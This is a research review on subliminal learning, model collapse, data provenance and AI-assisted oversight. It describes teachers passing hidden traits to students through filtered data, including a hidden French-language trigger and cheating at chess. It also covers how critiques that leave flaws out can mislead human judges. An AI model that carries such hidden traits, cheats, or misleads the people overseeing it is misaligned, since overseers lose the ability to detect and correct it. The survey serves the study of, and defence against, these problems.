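None of this proves what happens over a full training run. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes the theorem as a local statement near the shared starting point. After one step the student has new weights and a new Jacobian, and if d is large the linear approximation fails from the start. Longer runs are easier to test in a small network that recognises handwritten digits. The network has extra outputs that the teacher's training doesn't target, which *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) calls ghost outputs. They still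 change as the teacher learns to read digits, because they share layers with the digit outputs. A student with the same initial weights then learns to copy only the ghost outputs, on images of pure noise, and becomes better at reading digits it has never seen. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) reports evidence from this network that the student's updates keep moving it towards the trait over many steps, and that this contributes to the result. That supports the explanation for a small network, but a language model's fine-tuning is much further from the theorem's assumptions.

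Taken literally, the theorem also predicts nothing about the paraphrase experiment, because the teacher had the same weights as the student and differed only in its system prompt, which makes the weight difference d zero.

### How a prompt gets into the weights

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer a way to close this gap in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. Each layer of a language model passes a long list of numbers, called activations, to the next. Blank and colleagues recorded a model's activations with a prompt such as "You love cats" and with a neutral prompt, and averaged the difference. The result is a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers that pushes the model's behaviour towards the prompted trait when added to the activations.

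To test whether this vector causes the preference to pass on, they added it to a teacher with no cat prompt, and the teacher's number sequences still transmitted the preference. Nearly all of the effect disappeared when they kept the prompt but removed the vector. Fine-tuning shifted the student's activations in a very similar direction, and undoing that shift removed more than half of the preference.

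On this account, a steering vector makes the model talk about cats and also slightly changes which numbers it picks, for reasons specific to that model's weights. A filter removes the mentions of cats but leaves the changed number choices. The student learns to imitate those choices by building a similar vector into its own weights, which also gives it the preference for cats.

This also helps explain why preferences for some animals transfer and others do not. Blank and colleagues tried 16 animals in Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, adding the vector never made the original model name the animal, and the students did not acquire those preferences either. The weak results for owls and wolves in the paraphrase experiment may have a similar cause, but outsiders can't check because OpenAI has not released GPT-4.1 nano's weights. Blank and colleagues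 reproduced the paraphrase effect in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a preference for tigers, and again found a single vector behind it.

If the choice of numbers depends on one model's peculiarities, steering a model with its own vector should do little to help it predict another model's text. Blank and colleagues tested this with Qwen and OLMo, an open model from a different developer. They steered each model with its own vector for a trait and measured how well it predicted text that either model had written under the corresponding prompt. Steering reliably helped a model predict its own text, but OLMo's vectors made OLMo worse at predicting Qwen's numbers. This agrees with the account, but the evidence is indirect because they did not train a student from one family on the other's data.

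Researchers disagree about how general the effect is. Blank and colleagues found it only with low-rank fine-tuning, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. They also needed a training rule that rescales the step for each weight. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) treats the whole effect as a by-product of the low-rank method. But *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports the effect when all the weights change, and also with plain gradient steps after enough tuning. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found it with both conditions at once in a small model, Pythia-160M. Low-rank training therefore doesn't seem to be necessary, but a developer who changes the settings may see a much weaker effect or none.

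The signal in the data can be sparse. In *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues trace it mainly to "divergence tokens", the words or parts of words where teachers with different preferences would have chosen differently. These make up roughly 5% to 18% of the tokens. Schrodi and colleagues also found that rewording the prompts or mixing in data from other teachers mostly suppresses the transfer of the preference, which is somewhat reassuring for developers whose data come from many models.

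The signal can also be as crude as how often the teacher uses each number. Tang and colleagues replaced the numbers in a teacher's sequences with random draws that matched only those frequencies. The scrambled sequences still produced 40% to 92% of the original transfer in Pythia, but only 5% to 36% in larger OLMo models. Comparing the frequencies with a neutral teacher's would reveal this part of the signal. Reading the sequences one at a time would not, because slight differences in frequency show up only across many sequences.

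### Between model families

Cloud and colleagues found that number sequences mostly did not pass on a preference when teacher and student came from different base models. Later results conflict, mainly over whether the effect is zero or small.

*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) compares a Qwen student and a Llama student trained on the same million number sequences, which a Qwen model wrote with a prompt about loving cats. After training, the Qwen student named the cat in 57% to 80% of its answers. The Llama student did so in a few percent, up from none of 1,000 answers before training. Each setting had only one training run, but smaller experiments with two runs per student showed the same gap.

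Tang and colleagues varied the relationship between teacher and student more systematically. When both were the same Pythia model, 97% of students ended up with a stronger preference than every control student. Between Pythia and OLMo, 14% did, still over three times what chance would plausibly produce. Among those students, the median rise was 35.3 percentage points within one Pythia model and 2.5 points between the two families. Transfer can therefore happen without shared initial weights, training text or architecture, but it is usually far weaker.

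Preferences seem to pass between model families more easily through ordinary language than through numbers. Andrew Draganov and colleagues passed preferences between families through filtered answers to general questions. But Gisler and colleagues point out that those answers still contained hints related to the preferences. Different models share the meanings of words, so a student from any family could have learned from such hints. Gisler and colleagues used a single model, so nobody has yet shown that strictly faithful paraphrases can pass a preference between families.

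An overseer can't tell how a file will affect a model just by inspecting the file, however good the inspection. The same million number sequences had a large effect on one student and a slight effect on the other. To estimate the effect in advance, a developer needs to know which model wrote the data and how closely that model is related to the one that will be trained on it.

### Abilities, hidden triggers and scores

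In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested whether traits more complicated than a harmless fondness for dolphins, which a short prompt can produce, could pass between models in the same way. They trained a Qwen model to count letters in lists of words, which raised its accuracy to about 97%. This teacher then answered 11,000 unrelated requests. After filtering out anything about letters or spelling, they trained a copy of the original model, the student, on the answers. The student's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3% to 44.1%, while a control student trained on the original model's answers to the same requests scored 26.6%. When they trained only the attention layers, which combine information from different words, in both teacher and student, the student reached 59.8%.

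One experiment used a teacher model built to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. Students trained only on its number sequences answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with female names and on none with male names. In another experiment, a steering vector made the teacher cheat at a chess game that it could not win honestly. Students trained on its number sequences tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model.

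At each position in the number sequences, the French and chess students trained on the teacher's probabilities for the 32 most likely next tokens, which show what it nearly wrote as well as what it wrote. Developers often train students this way. A student that saw only the numbers still learned the French rule, but it needed 4.5 million sequences instead of 90,000, and the rate was lower (8.5% at the end of training, after 17.0% a little earlier). On the hardest task, predicting the outputs of a small random neural network, the student learned something with the probabilities but only the answer format without them. The letter-counting result is the most worrying for someone who inspects ordinary text, because those students trained only on the teacher's visible words.

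These abilities are harder to explain with a steering vector, which may account for a simple preference but not for everything a student can pick up. Dubiński and colleagues optimised a single vector for each of two tasks, letter counting and the random network. On the random network, the vector did as well as the subliminal student for inputs like those in training, but much worse for inputs in between. On letter counting, it did worse than the better student and failed completely on counts higher than those in training, where that student still got 11.1% right.

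A teacher can pass on a trait without writing any of the text. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026), a student learned from its own answers, which were scored by an AI judge with a hidden trait. The trait reached the student in 17 of 48 experimental designs, including some where the answers contained only numbers. A preference learned from number sequences can also affect pictures. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026), an image generator that used such a student to interpret its text prompts drew the student's preferred animal more often.

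### Decay over generations

Student models often become teachers themselves. Repeated training on generated text can degrade models, which is called model collapse, but it can also preserve a hidden trait. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) followed an owl preference through ten generations of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They trained the first teacher on text about owls, which raised the share of its test answers that mentioned owls from 0% to 100%. Each later generation was a fresh copy of the original model, trained only on number sequences that the previous generation produced. The share fell to 55.6% in the first generation of students and to 21.1% in the tenth.

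The trait decayed slowly after the first step, but these figures come from three chains. Vo and colleagues chose two of the three first teachers because an unusually large share of their output passed the filter, so a typical chain might lose the trait sooner. Some other teachers in the study wrote so many words among their numbers that the filter discarded over 97% of their output, leaving little for a student to learn from.

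Vo and colleagues also measured how far each student's activations had moved in the direction that owl training had moved the teachers'. In the tenth generation, this measure was still more than half of the teacher's value. They then removed Qwen's default system prompt, which had been present throughout training, and asked the same questions. The tenth-generation students no longer mentioned owls, but the internal measure stayed positive for every question. A developer who tested such a student with the wrong system prompt would have concluded that the data were harmless.

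### Finding the signal

Filters for meaning fail because they don't look for the signal itself, which several groups have tried to detect. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, search for a readable prompt that accounts for a dataset. They show that in theory the data from a prompted teacher are enough to identify its prompt. In the standard experiments, their method, SALVE, reliably produced prompts that named the teacher's trait, sometimes even where students had failed to learn it. Amjith and colleagues identify the trait of nearly every student from its weights after training. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) examines what the original model's activations and gradients reveal about the data before anyone trains on them. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) concludes that data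 attribution, which tries to trace a model's behaviour to particular training examples, does not work reliably for this purpose.

Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, aim to find and remove a trait without knowing in advance what it is. Their method, STIFLE, needs several datasets on different tasks, all from one teacher. They fine-tune the original model separately on each dataset and record how the weights change. The changes due to useful skills should vary a lot from task to task, whereas a trait that affects everything the teacher writes should change the weights in a similar way each time.

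Suppose four datasets move the weights by 2, 2, 8 and 8 in a direction that represents some skill, and by 0.9, 1.1, 0.9 and 1.1 in the direction of the trait. The average movement is 5 for the skill and 1 for the trait, so a plain average would mostly show the skill. The variances are 9 and 0.01, so dividing each average by its variance gives about 0.6 for the skill and 100 for the trait, which makes the trait stand out. STIFLE does the equivalent calculation across all the directions in which the datasets differ.

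Egan and colleagues tested this on animal preferences in ten tasks, including code, news summaries and lists of minerals. For each task, they estimated the direction from the other nine and subtracted it from the student's changes. The right amount of subtraction removed the preference with almost no loss of performance. When they subtracted several times that amount, the student began to mention the animal in answers to questions like "What is the capital of France?", so an investigator could identify the preference without testing for it.

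STIFLE always returns some direction, even when there is no trait to find, so a person has to interpret the result. Egan and colleagues used one model, low-rank fine-tuning and the same prompt for a given animal in every task. They leave open whether the method would find a trait that appears only under certain conditions, such as the rule about French and female names.

### Would a good detector make origin unnecessary?

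The signal must be somewhere in the data. If we had a perfect test for it and knew the student model and the training method, then in principle knowing where the data came from would not help us predict its effect on the student.

The existing methods don't achieve this, and some require the investigator to know the data's origin beforehand. STIFLE works only if the investigator knows that all the datasets came from the same teacher and has the base model that teacher and student share. SALVE searches for the prompt behind a dataset, but a prompt leads to particular outputs only in a particular model, so the search presumably depends on knowing or guessing which model generated the data.

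A detector that needed no such help would also have to miss very little, as a proof checker does. If it missed even a tenth of the datasets that carry a harmful trait, data from a suspect teacher that passed the check would still be far riskier than data from a trusted one. Nobody yet knows how much existing methods would miss in practice, because the researchers mostly planted the traits themselves and knew what a correct answer looked like.

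Gisler and colleagues suggest tracking where data came from and testing the teacher directly for unwanted traits. This avoids searching thousands of paraphrases for a signal that may be too faint to see in any of them, but the test can miss a trait that appears only under certain conditions.

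## Repeated training on generated text

A set of generated texts could be poor training material even if a developer removed every hidden preference from it and an editor found each text accurate and well written. The set also has to cover its subject in roughly the right proportions. For example, a thousand true sentences about colds and headaches are a bad sample of medicine. An editor who reads them one by one will find nothing to correct, because the problem is what the set leaves out, and model collapse can begin with such omissions.

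### How a sample narrows

A normal distribution is a bell-shaped curve determined by its mean and its variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean. Suppose we draw 100 points from a normal distribution and fit a new one to them by maximum likelihood, which picks the mean and variance that make those points most probable. We then draw 100 new points from the fitted curve, discard the old ones, fit again, and repeat.

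Maximum likelihood doesn't know the true mean μ, so it measures the spread of the points around their own average x̄. For n points,

average of (x − x̄)² = average of (x − μ)² − (x̄ − μ)².

The first term on the right has an expected value of σ², the true variance, and the second has an expected value of σ²/n. The expected variance of the fit is therefore σ²(n − 1)/n, or 99% of the true variance when n is 100. Each further round multiplies the expected variance by 0.99, so about 37% of the true variance remains after 100 rounds.

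Hardly any point in the last round would look wrong, because the original distribution often produces such values, but the rare values mostly disappear. In a run whose variance has fallen to 37% of its original level and whose mean has not changed, values more than two of the original standard deviations from the mean turn up about once in 1,000 points, compared with once in 22 at the start.

Testing each batch as a whole wouldn't catch the loss as it happens, either, because chance alone typically shifts the variance of 100 points by about 14%, far more than a loss of 1%. The last batch is a good sample of a narrower distribution, so someone looking at those 100 points would have no reason to think anything was missing unless they knew that the points came from the hundredth model in a chain.

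Dividing by 99 instead of 100 when computing the variance keeps the expected variance constant from round to round, but Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024) prove in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* that it does not prevent collapse. In every run (strictly, with probability one), the variance still shrinks towards zero, because the changes multiply. If a variance rises by half in one round and falls by half in the next, the average change is zero but only 75% of the variance is left. The average over all runs stays constant because a few runs have unusually large variances. With 100 points a round, the median run keeps about 36% of its variance after 100 rounds when dividing by 99, and about 13% when dividing by 100.

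Suresh and colleagues also study a model that only reproduces word frequencies. If a word occurs once in a long text, a new text of the same length has a 37% chance of not containing it, and a model trained on that new text never produces the word again. A word that occurs ten times has a less than 1 in 20,000 chance of being lost in the first round. Over k rounds, a word that occurred m times at the start survives with probability at least 1 − exp(−m/k). After 100 rounds, a word that started with 1,000 occurrences is almost certain to remain, while a word that started with ten has probably gone. Real language models rarely give a word a probability of exactly zero, so they should lose words less abruptly.

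### Replacing the data or adding to it

The problem became widely known through Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They distinguish early collapse, in which a model loses information about rare cases, from late collapse, in which its output bears little resemblance to the original data and often varies much less. They fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia text and had it write a continuation of every passage. They trained the next model on those continuations and repeated the process. Later models predicted real Wikipedia text less well, but the degradation was minor when each round also included a random 10% of the original data.

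The later models produced more and more text that was very likely under the first model, as the simple examples suggest. But they also produced some text that the first model would never have produced. So the invisible narrowing can come with errors that a reader could spot in a single text.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, questioned the assumption that each model's output replaces all earlier data. On the web, new text is mostly added to the old. They trained small language models from scratch on simple children's stories. Later models became worse at predicting the original kind of story when generated stories replaced the previous dataset, but did as well as the first model or better when generated stories were added to all the earlier data. The larger amount of text did not explain the difference, because models trained on purely generated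 datasets that grew at the same rate still got worse, though more slowly. Adding data helped less with pictures of faces, where the error still rose slowly and the generated faces lost details such as glasses.

The normal distribution shows why adding data helps. In round i, the newest 100 points make up only 1/i of the pool, so their sampling error moves the overall mean by 1/i as much as it would if they were alone. The resulting loss of variance depends on the square of that movement. The total expected loss is at most

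1% × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …) ≈ 1.6%,

however many rounds follow. Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, prove a slightly lower floor that holds whatever the size of the later batches: with 100 real points at the start, the expected variance never falls below 98% of the truth.

The children's stories came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the "real" data that protected Gerstgrasser and colleagues' models were synthetic. They could protect the models because they stayed the same while the models changed. The models were also tested on how well they predicted stories of that kind, not human writing. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) finds more generally that, in a network of models that learn from one another, a model can train on synthetic data alone without collapsing, provided that the data trace back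 only to stable sources. A label of "human" or "generated" isn't enough to establish this. A developer would need to know which model wrote the data and what that model had learned from.

### How serious the problem is

Researchers disagree about collapse partly because they define it differently. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, read 28 papers and found eight definitions. In one experiment, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it reported collapse because they counted any increase in error. Gerstgrasser and colleagues defined collapse as error that keeps growing, so they took the same graph as evidence that adding data avoids it.

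Schaeffer and colleagues do not expect web data to ruin future models, because real data remain available and developers keep improving their filters. In a simple model like the one for word frequencies, they calculate that complete collapse would take trillions of generations at the current scale of training data. They do expect models to lose some rare cases, but say nobody knows how many. Both forecasts can be true because rare words disappear long before a model has only one word left.

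Keeping the original data in the training set doesn't always prevent collapse. In *When Models Don't Collapse*, Barzilai and Shamir (2025) prove that it does for a broad class of models, provided the models satisfy standard smoothness conditions and each round adds enough data. This holds even when the original data become a vanishing share of the total. They also construct families of distributions for which the first model is excellent and the second fails with a fixed probability, although all the original data are still in the training set. These constructions are artificial, and Barzilai and Shamir think neural networks mostly satisfy the conditions, at least approximately. A milder problem is more likely in practice. A model trained on the accumulated pool can end up worse than one trained on the real data alone, as *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes.

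The damage can also be uneven. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) examines how Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct performs on school maths problems after fine-tuning on accumulated synthetic data. The training tended to reinforce skills that were already strong and degrade weak ones. An average score could stay level while this happened.

### What it is worth to know which data are real

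Turgeman and Tirer work out how much real data repeated training needs for the fitted distribution to converge to the true one. In their version of the normal example, every new batch mixes real and generated points, and the fitting procedure treats them all alike. Let r be the real share of a batch and w the batch's share of the whole pool when it is added. The fitted distribution converges to the true one exactly when the sum of r × w over all rounds grows without limit. If all batches are the same size, w is about 1/t in round t, so any constant r above zero is enough, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. If r falls as 1/√t, the sum is finite and some error always remains.

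Convergence can be extremely slow, though. If generated points make up less than half of each batch, the error in the mean shrinks at the same rate as with real data alone, apart from a constant factor. At 90% generated, halving the squared error takes 32 times as much data. At 99%, it takes about a million billion times as much. Eventual convergence is therefore of little use to a developer who will train only five more models. The slow rate also helps explain why *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) describes small, fixed shares of human data as insufficient and concludes that developers need more human data than earlier work implied.

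Suppose such a pool has a million points, 90% of them generated, so about 100,000 are real. Without labels showing which points are real, an estimate of the mean is only about as precise as one from 100 real points. With labels, someone could discard the generated points and have roughly a thousand times as much information. If generated points are in the minority, the gain from labels stays bounded as the pool grows.

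These figures come from a normal distribution, and language is far more complicated. Turgeman and Tirer also trained an image generator repeatedly on mixed pools of small photographs, with broadly similar results. Removing the generated images would have helped much more when they made up 75% of each batch than when they made up 25%. Contrary to the theory, quality eventually stopped improving when the generated share was high.

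Developers seldom have such labels for text from the web. *SynthSentry* (2026), which proposes a method for detecting contamination, points out that earlier studies of collapse give no way to tell whether an unlabelled collection contains generated text. This is one argument for making developers disclose synthetic data when they release it.

### Choosing among generated texts

Developers usually filter generated text before they train on it, and a filter that favours typical examples can speed up the narrowing. In the example with the normal distribution, if someone keeps only the half of the points nearest the mean, a single round leaves about 14% of the variance instead of 99%. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) cites research in which biased selection accelerated collapse.

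In *Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing*, Armstrong (2026) tested first whether a classifier can recover a text's source and then whether knowing the source helps a developer choose better. Seven models each wrote 16,384 texts about financial risk, and classifiers learned to identify which model wrote each text, a task where guessing would be right 14% of the time. Armstrong then had other models rewrite the texts in several ways.

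| Version of the text | Word-based classifier | Neural-network classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.7% | 96.0% |
| Translated into another language and back | 96.7% | 78.7% |
| Paraphrased | 53.1% | 54.7% |
| Rewritten to hide the source | 46.9% | 48.9% |
| Rewritten in the style of company filings | 29.0% | 9.4% |

Rewriting had not erased the traces of the source. Armstrong trained another classifier, which used character sequences, on examples of each kind of rewriting, and it was over 99% accurate on all of them. But someone who does not know how a text was altered may not have the right examples to train on. Allowing a classifier to abstain when unsure did not solve this, because after the change of style it still gave a single, wrong answer for 41% of texts.

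Telling generated text from human text was much easier. Given one of each, the word-based classifier would rank them correctly more than 9,999 times in 10,000, even after rewriting. Armstrong limits this result to the human texts in the study. Those were paragraphs from companies' annual reports, while the generated texts were summaries, so the classifier may partly have learned to tell a summary from an extract.

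For the second question, Armstrong began each run with Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and trained it for three rounds. In each round, the model answered 160 prompts about financial risk, and Armstrong used a rule to select 80 of the answers and fine-tuned the model on them. One rule kept the answers whose source the classifier was least sure of. The other kept the answers with the lowest perplexity under a separate, fixed model. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text. Armstrong measured each retrained model's perplexity on 200 paragraphs that people had written before 2020, so a rise meant that the model had got worse.

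It rose by 7.54 points a round under the perplexity rule, 7.37 under the source rule and 7.39 with a random choice. If the first two rules had the same effect, a gap at least as large as the one between them (0.176 before rounding) would appear by chance about three times in four (p = 0.746). The two rules did select different texts, sharing on average 36 or 37 of their 80 choices, while two random selections would share about 40.

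Armstrong does not conclude that the rules are equally good. Each rule had only five runs, and the 95% interval for the difference extends from −0.794 to +1.267 points a round. The upper end is about a sixth of the whole rise. According to Armstrong's simulations, the experiment would have detected a true difference of half a point 16% of the time and a difference of one point only 48% of the time, so it can't rule out a one-point difference.

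The study also did not compare training on human text with training on generated text, because the current model wrote all 160 candidate answers in each round. The source score could only measure how much each answer resembled the styles of seven other models, since the classifier had not been trained on text from the current model. A true record of provenance would have been the same for every answer, so it could not have helped anyone choose between them. The result is therefore not evidence against separating real from generated data in a mixed pool, where Turgeman and Tirer find that labels of origin can help a great deal.

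### A dataset in which origin gives away the answer

GooseReason-0.7M, a dataset for training models to reason, contains about 700,000 multiple-choice questions on mathematics, code and science. Its makers took real documents, removed a passage from each and had a model write plausible but wrong replacements. The correct option is always the original passage, so anyone who knew which option came from the document could answer every question without understanding it.

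Xin (2026), in *When a Data Artifact Isn't a Shortcut*, asked whether a model in training finds this shortcut. Xin first tested whether a classifier could separate the two kinds of option using five surface statistics, such as the share of rare words and the variation in sentence length. Given one option of each kind, the classifier would rank them correctly 56% of the time. For code the figure was 42%, worse than guessing. In the ten code questions Xin examined, every wrong option was the correct code with one small change, such as "<" turned into ">", so the surface statistics of the two kinds differed little.

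Xin then trained two copies of Qwen3-1.7B, rewarding correct answers. The first copy trained on the original questions. The second trained on a version in which a model had reworded every option (or, for code, changed only names and formatting), which was meant to remove the traces of origin. Both copies took a test with reworded options, then took it again with one wrong option restored to its original wording. If the first copy had learned to follow traces of origin, the restored option should have misled it more than the second. The first copy's accuracy fell by 2.1 percentage points and the second's by 2.7. Xin found no sign that the model had exploited the traces.

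This is weak evidence that models would ignore such a shortcut. Each copy trained once, for only 60 steps, and then got 28% to 30% of the unmodified questions right, when guessing among four options gives 25%. Models that had learned so little about the task had probably not had time to learn a subtle shortcut either. The test is also questionable because a model had written the restored option, so a student that had learned to prefer human text would have no clear reason to choose it.

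### When people trust generated data more than measurements

People who build AI systems do not always consider recorded data the safer choice. Gopinath, Bosch and Olsson (2026), in *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems*, interviewed 16 practitioners from nine organisations. One trusted synthetic depth data, which give the distance to each object in a scene, more than outdoor measurements, because the measurements were unreliable. A program that draws a scene has to place every object first, so it can supply exact distances.

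Another interviewee, who worked with data from vehicle fleets, used artificial scenarios to cover cases too rare to observe. The most severe crashes destroy the equipment that records them, so the team could study 10,000 crashes and still lack the worst tenth, which the interviewee estimated included 95% of the fatal accidents. The sample systematically missed the rarest and most important cases, even though every record was genuine and no model was involved.

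Other interviewees were more wary of synthetic data. One pointed out that when a generator starts from a few real examples, its output clusters around them, so the dataset grows without covering the boundaries between categories. Another called generated text "silver data" at best and worried about models training endlessly on their own output. These are individual judgements, and nine of the 16 interviewees worked on vehicles or other safety-critical systems. Still, the judgements suggest that practitioners weigh the particular faults of each source rather than always ranking measured data above generated data.

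Offenhuber (2025), in *Synthetic Data and the Shifting Ground of Truth*, goes further and argues that the quality of synthetic data depends on what the data do rather than what they represent. Deliberately unrealistic examples can make a model more robust. If a vision system fails to recognise people in hats, a developer can paint hats onto the training pictures, and it doesn't matter whether the hats are real if the system improves.

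But someone has to check whether the model has improved. In another of Offenhuber's examples, researchers had too few scans of rare brain tumours, so they trained a model on generated scans and then measured how well it recognised real tumours. The test is valid only if the tumours in it are in fact real. One practitioner whom Gopinath and colleagues interviewed likewise set different standards of authenticity for training data and validation data.

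## AI-written critiques read by human judges

Developers often depend on people to judge a model's answers, which gets harder as the answers get longer and more technical. A rater comparing two long programs may prefer the one whose bug is harder to see, and training on that preference rewards the model for mistakes that raters miss. Scalable oversight methods are meant to let people supervise AI whose work they cannot fully check unaided. In one of the simplest, a model writes a critique pointing out flaws in an answer, and a person reads the critique before judging the answer. The method relies on flaws being easier to confirm than to find. A reviewer may read a thousand lines without noticing that a program crashes on an empty list, but can confirm it in seconds once a critique points it out.

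Saunders and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, tested this on summaries. People who saw a model's critiques reported more flaws, gave the summaries lower ratings, and took only slightly longer. Reports of minor flaws increased most, but reports of more serious flaws also increased. Most of the critiques people submitted drew on the model's, and they edited only 15.3% of the model critiques they used. A collection of their critiques would therefore contain a lot of the model's wording.

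*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a set of models that OpenAI trained to criticise code. When the code contained a model's natural mistakes, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. The critics also caught more bugs than contractors paid to review code, and found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated "flawless". But they sometimes reported bugs that did not exist. Contractors working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones.

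### Pointers and verdicts

A judge can use a critique to locate a possible flaw and then check whether the flaw is there. If the critique gives an input that should crash the program, the judge can run the program on that input. If the program crashes, it hardly matters whether a model, a colleague or a competitor wrote the critique, just as a proof checker makes it unnecessary to trust a proof's author. This holds only for the claim that this particular flaw exists. Checking for an imaginary bug wastes some of the judge's time but does no further harm.

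A judge can also accept a critique's conclusion without checking it, for example that an answer is wrong, that a paper deserves a 6, or that a program has no serious flaws. The judge is then trusting the critic, so the critic's record and motives matter, as does whether it is likely to make the same errors as the model that wrote the answer.

As with argument and testimony, the same sentence can be a pointer for a specialist, who can check the problem it describes, and a verdict for everyone else, who has to take it on trust. Even people who can check a claim sometimes make mistakes. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) offers guarantees for a person who checks a single model's claims, which depend on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly.

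### A list of true flaws can mislead

Suppose answer A has three flaws and answer B has ten equally serious ones. A critic lists all three of A's flaws and two of B's. The judge confirms that all five flaws are real and prefers B, the worse answer.

Omissions also matter with a single answer. Suppose a judge thinks there is a 50% chance that a paper has a fatal flaw. A critique lists five minor flaws, and she confirms them all. If the critic reports 90% of fatal flaws, the probability falls to 9% because the critique lists none. If the critic never notices or never mentions fatal flaws, the probability stays at 50%. Confirming the five flaws shows her that the critic is accurate about what it reports, but not how much it leaves out. To learn that, she would need to know who wrote the critique and how that critic did on papers whose flaws were already known.

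*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* cites a 2023 experiment in which human advisers argued for an answer that was wrong half the time. Many of the judges' errors arose because the adviser had obscured the relevant evidence.

### When a model helps people check its own answers

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies in which people knew that a model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". In the first, 192 people each answered four questions with two possible answers. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The model's direct answer was right for three of each person's four questions. People first gave their own answer and a probability for it. Half then read model-written arguments for both answers. After that, everyone questioned GPT-3.5 as they liked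 and answered again.

Accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but people would have scored 75% by simply accepting the model's direct answers. People who had not seen the two arguments scored 69%, significantly below the model, while those who had seen them scored 73%, not significantly different from the model. The arguments made no significant difference to the overall improvement. In an analysis not planned in advance, however, they raised accuracy on the questions the model got wrong.

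Each person faced one such question, and 72 of the 192 (38%) got it right, which is worse than tossing a coin. In 20 of those 72 conversations, GPT-3.5 argued for the right answer this time. In another 40, the person caught it in a contradiction, pieced the answer together from several replies, or both. Recchia and colleagues point out that looking for contradictions would not work against a model whose mistakes were consistent with one another.

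The second study gave people more time and outside sources. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. Before the research, they saw GPT-4's reasoning and its answer, which was again right 75% of the time. Half the freelancers also received a list of research questions written by GPT-4 to help them check its answer. For a Lojban translation, for example, GPT-4 suggested looking up the two verbs that distinguished the options.

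People with this guidance answered 73% of the questions correctly and people without it 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. Neither group did better than the model. The guided group did significantly worse in the first of two waves of participants, but not in the second. The researchers had changed the instructions and the pay for the second wave.

People in both groups became more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research, even when that answer was wrong. One person who had accepted a wrong answer explained, "I saw no reasoning that pointed to Option B being the correct answer."

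Some increase in confidence after a fruitless search is reasonable. If research exposes 40% of wrong answers and never casts doubt on a right one, someone who starts at 75% confidence and finds nothing should rise to 83%. But those who find the error should drop to zero, so average confidence in wrong answers should fall from 75% to 50%. In the study it rose, which suggests that people gave too much weight to finding no contradiction, or to finding support for a minor part of the answer.

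The research questions often led people to look in the wrong places. In the version of the work published in 2026, Recchia and colleagues report that, for the twelve questions GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought an average of 39% of its suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. Among those GPT-4 had marked as high priority, the figure was still only 55%. Even if GPT-4 had no intention to mislead, someone who followed the list faithfully could spend much of the 20 minutes confirming things that were true but irrelevant.

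Recchia and colleagues also re-examined a more hopeful result from 2022. Bowman and colleagues had found that people who conversed with a model answered difficult questions better than either the people or the model alone, and suggested that cross-examining the model had helped. But in the transcripts for factual questions, conversations that ended in a right answer averaged 4.5 turns, compared with 5.6 for those that ended in a wrong answer, and people did best when they asked the model nothing. Recchia and colleagues suspect that people answered on their own when they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the model.

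That strategy can score higher than either the person or the model alone, without anyone assessing the model's reasoning. Suppose a person knows 30% of the answers and the model is right 60% of the time, whether or not the person knows the answer. Together they score 72%, 12 points more than the model alone. If the model is right 95% of the time, they score 96.5%, a gain of only 1.5 points. The advantage comes from knowledge the person has and the model lacks, so it disappears as models learn more.

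The transcripts do not prove this, since people may have talked longer about harder questions. The explanation also doesn't cover Bowman and colleagues' other task, in which people answered questions about long stories they had no time to read in full. There, conversation length had no significant relationship with accuracy.

### Newer models and opposing advisers

Recchia and colleagues used two models from 2023, both far weaker than current ones. Most of the participants were laypeople facing specialised questions. Recchia and colleagues themselves say that their results reveal little about scalable oversight in general.

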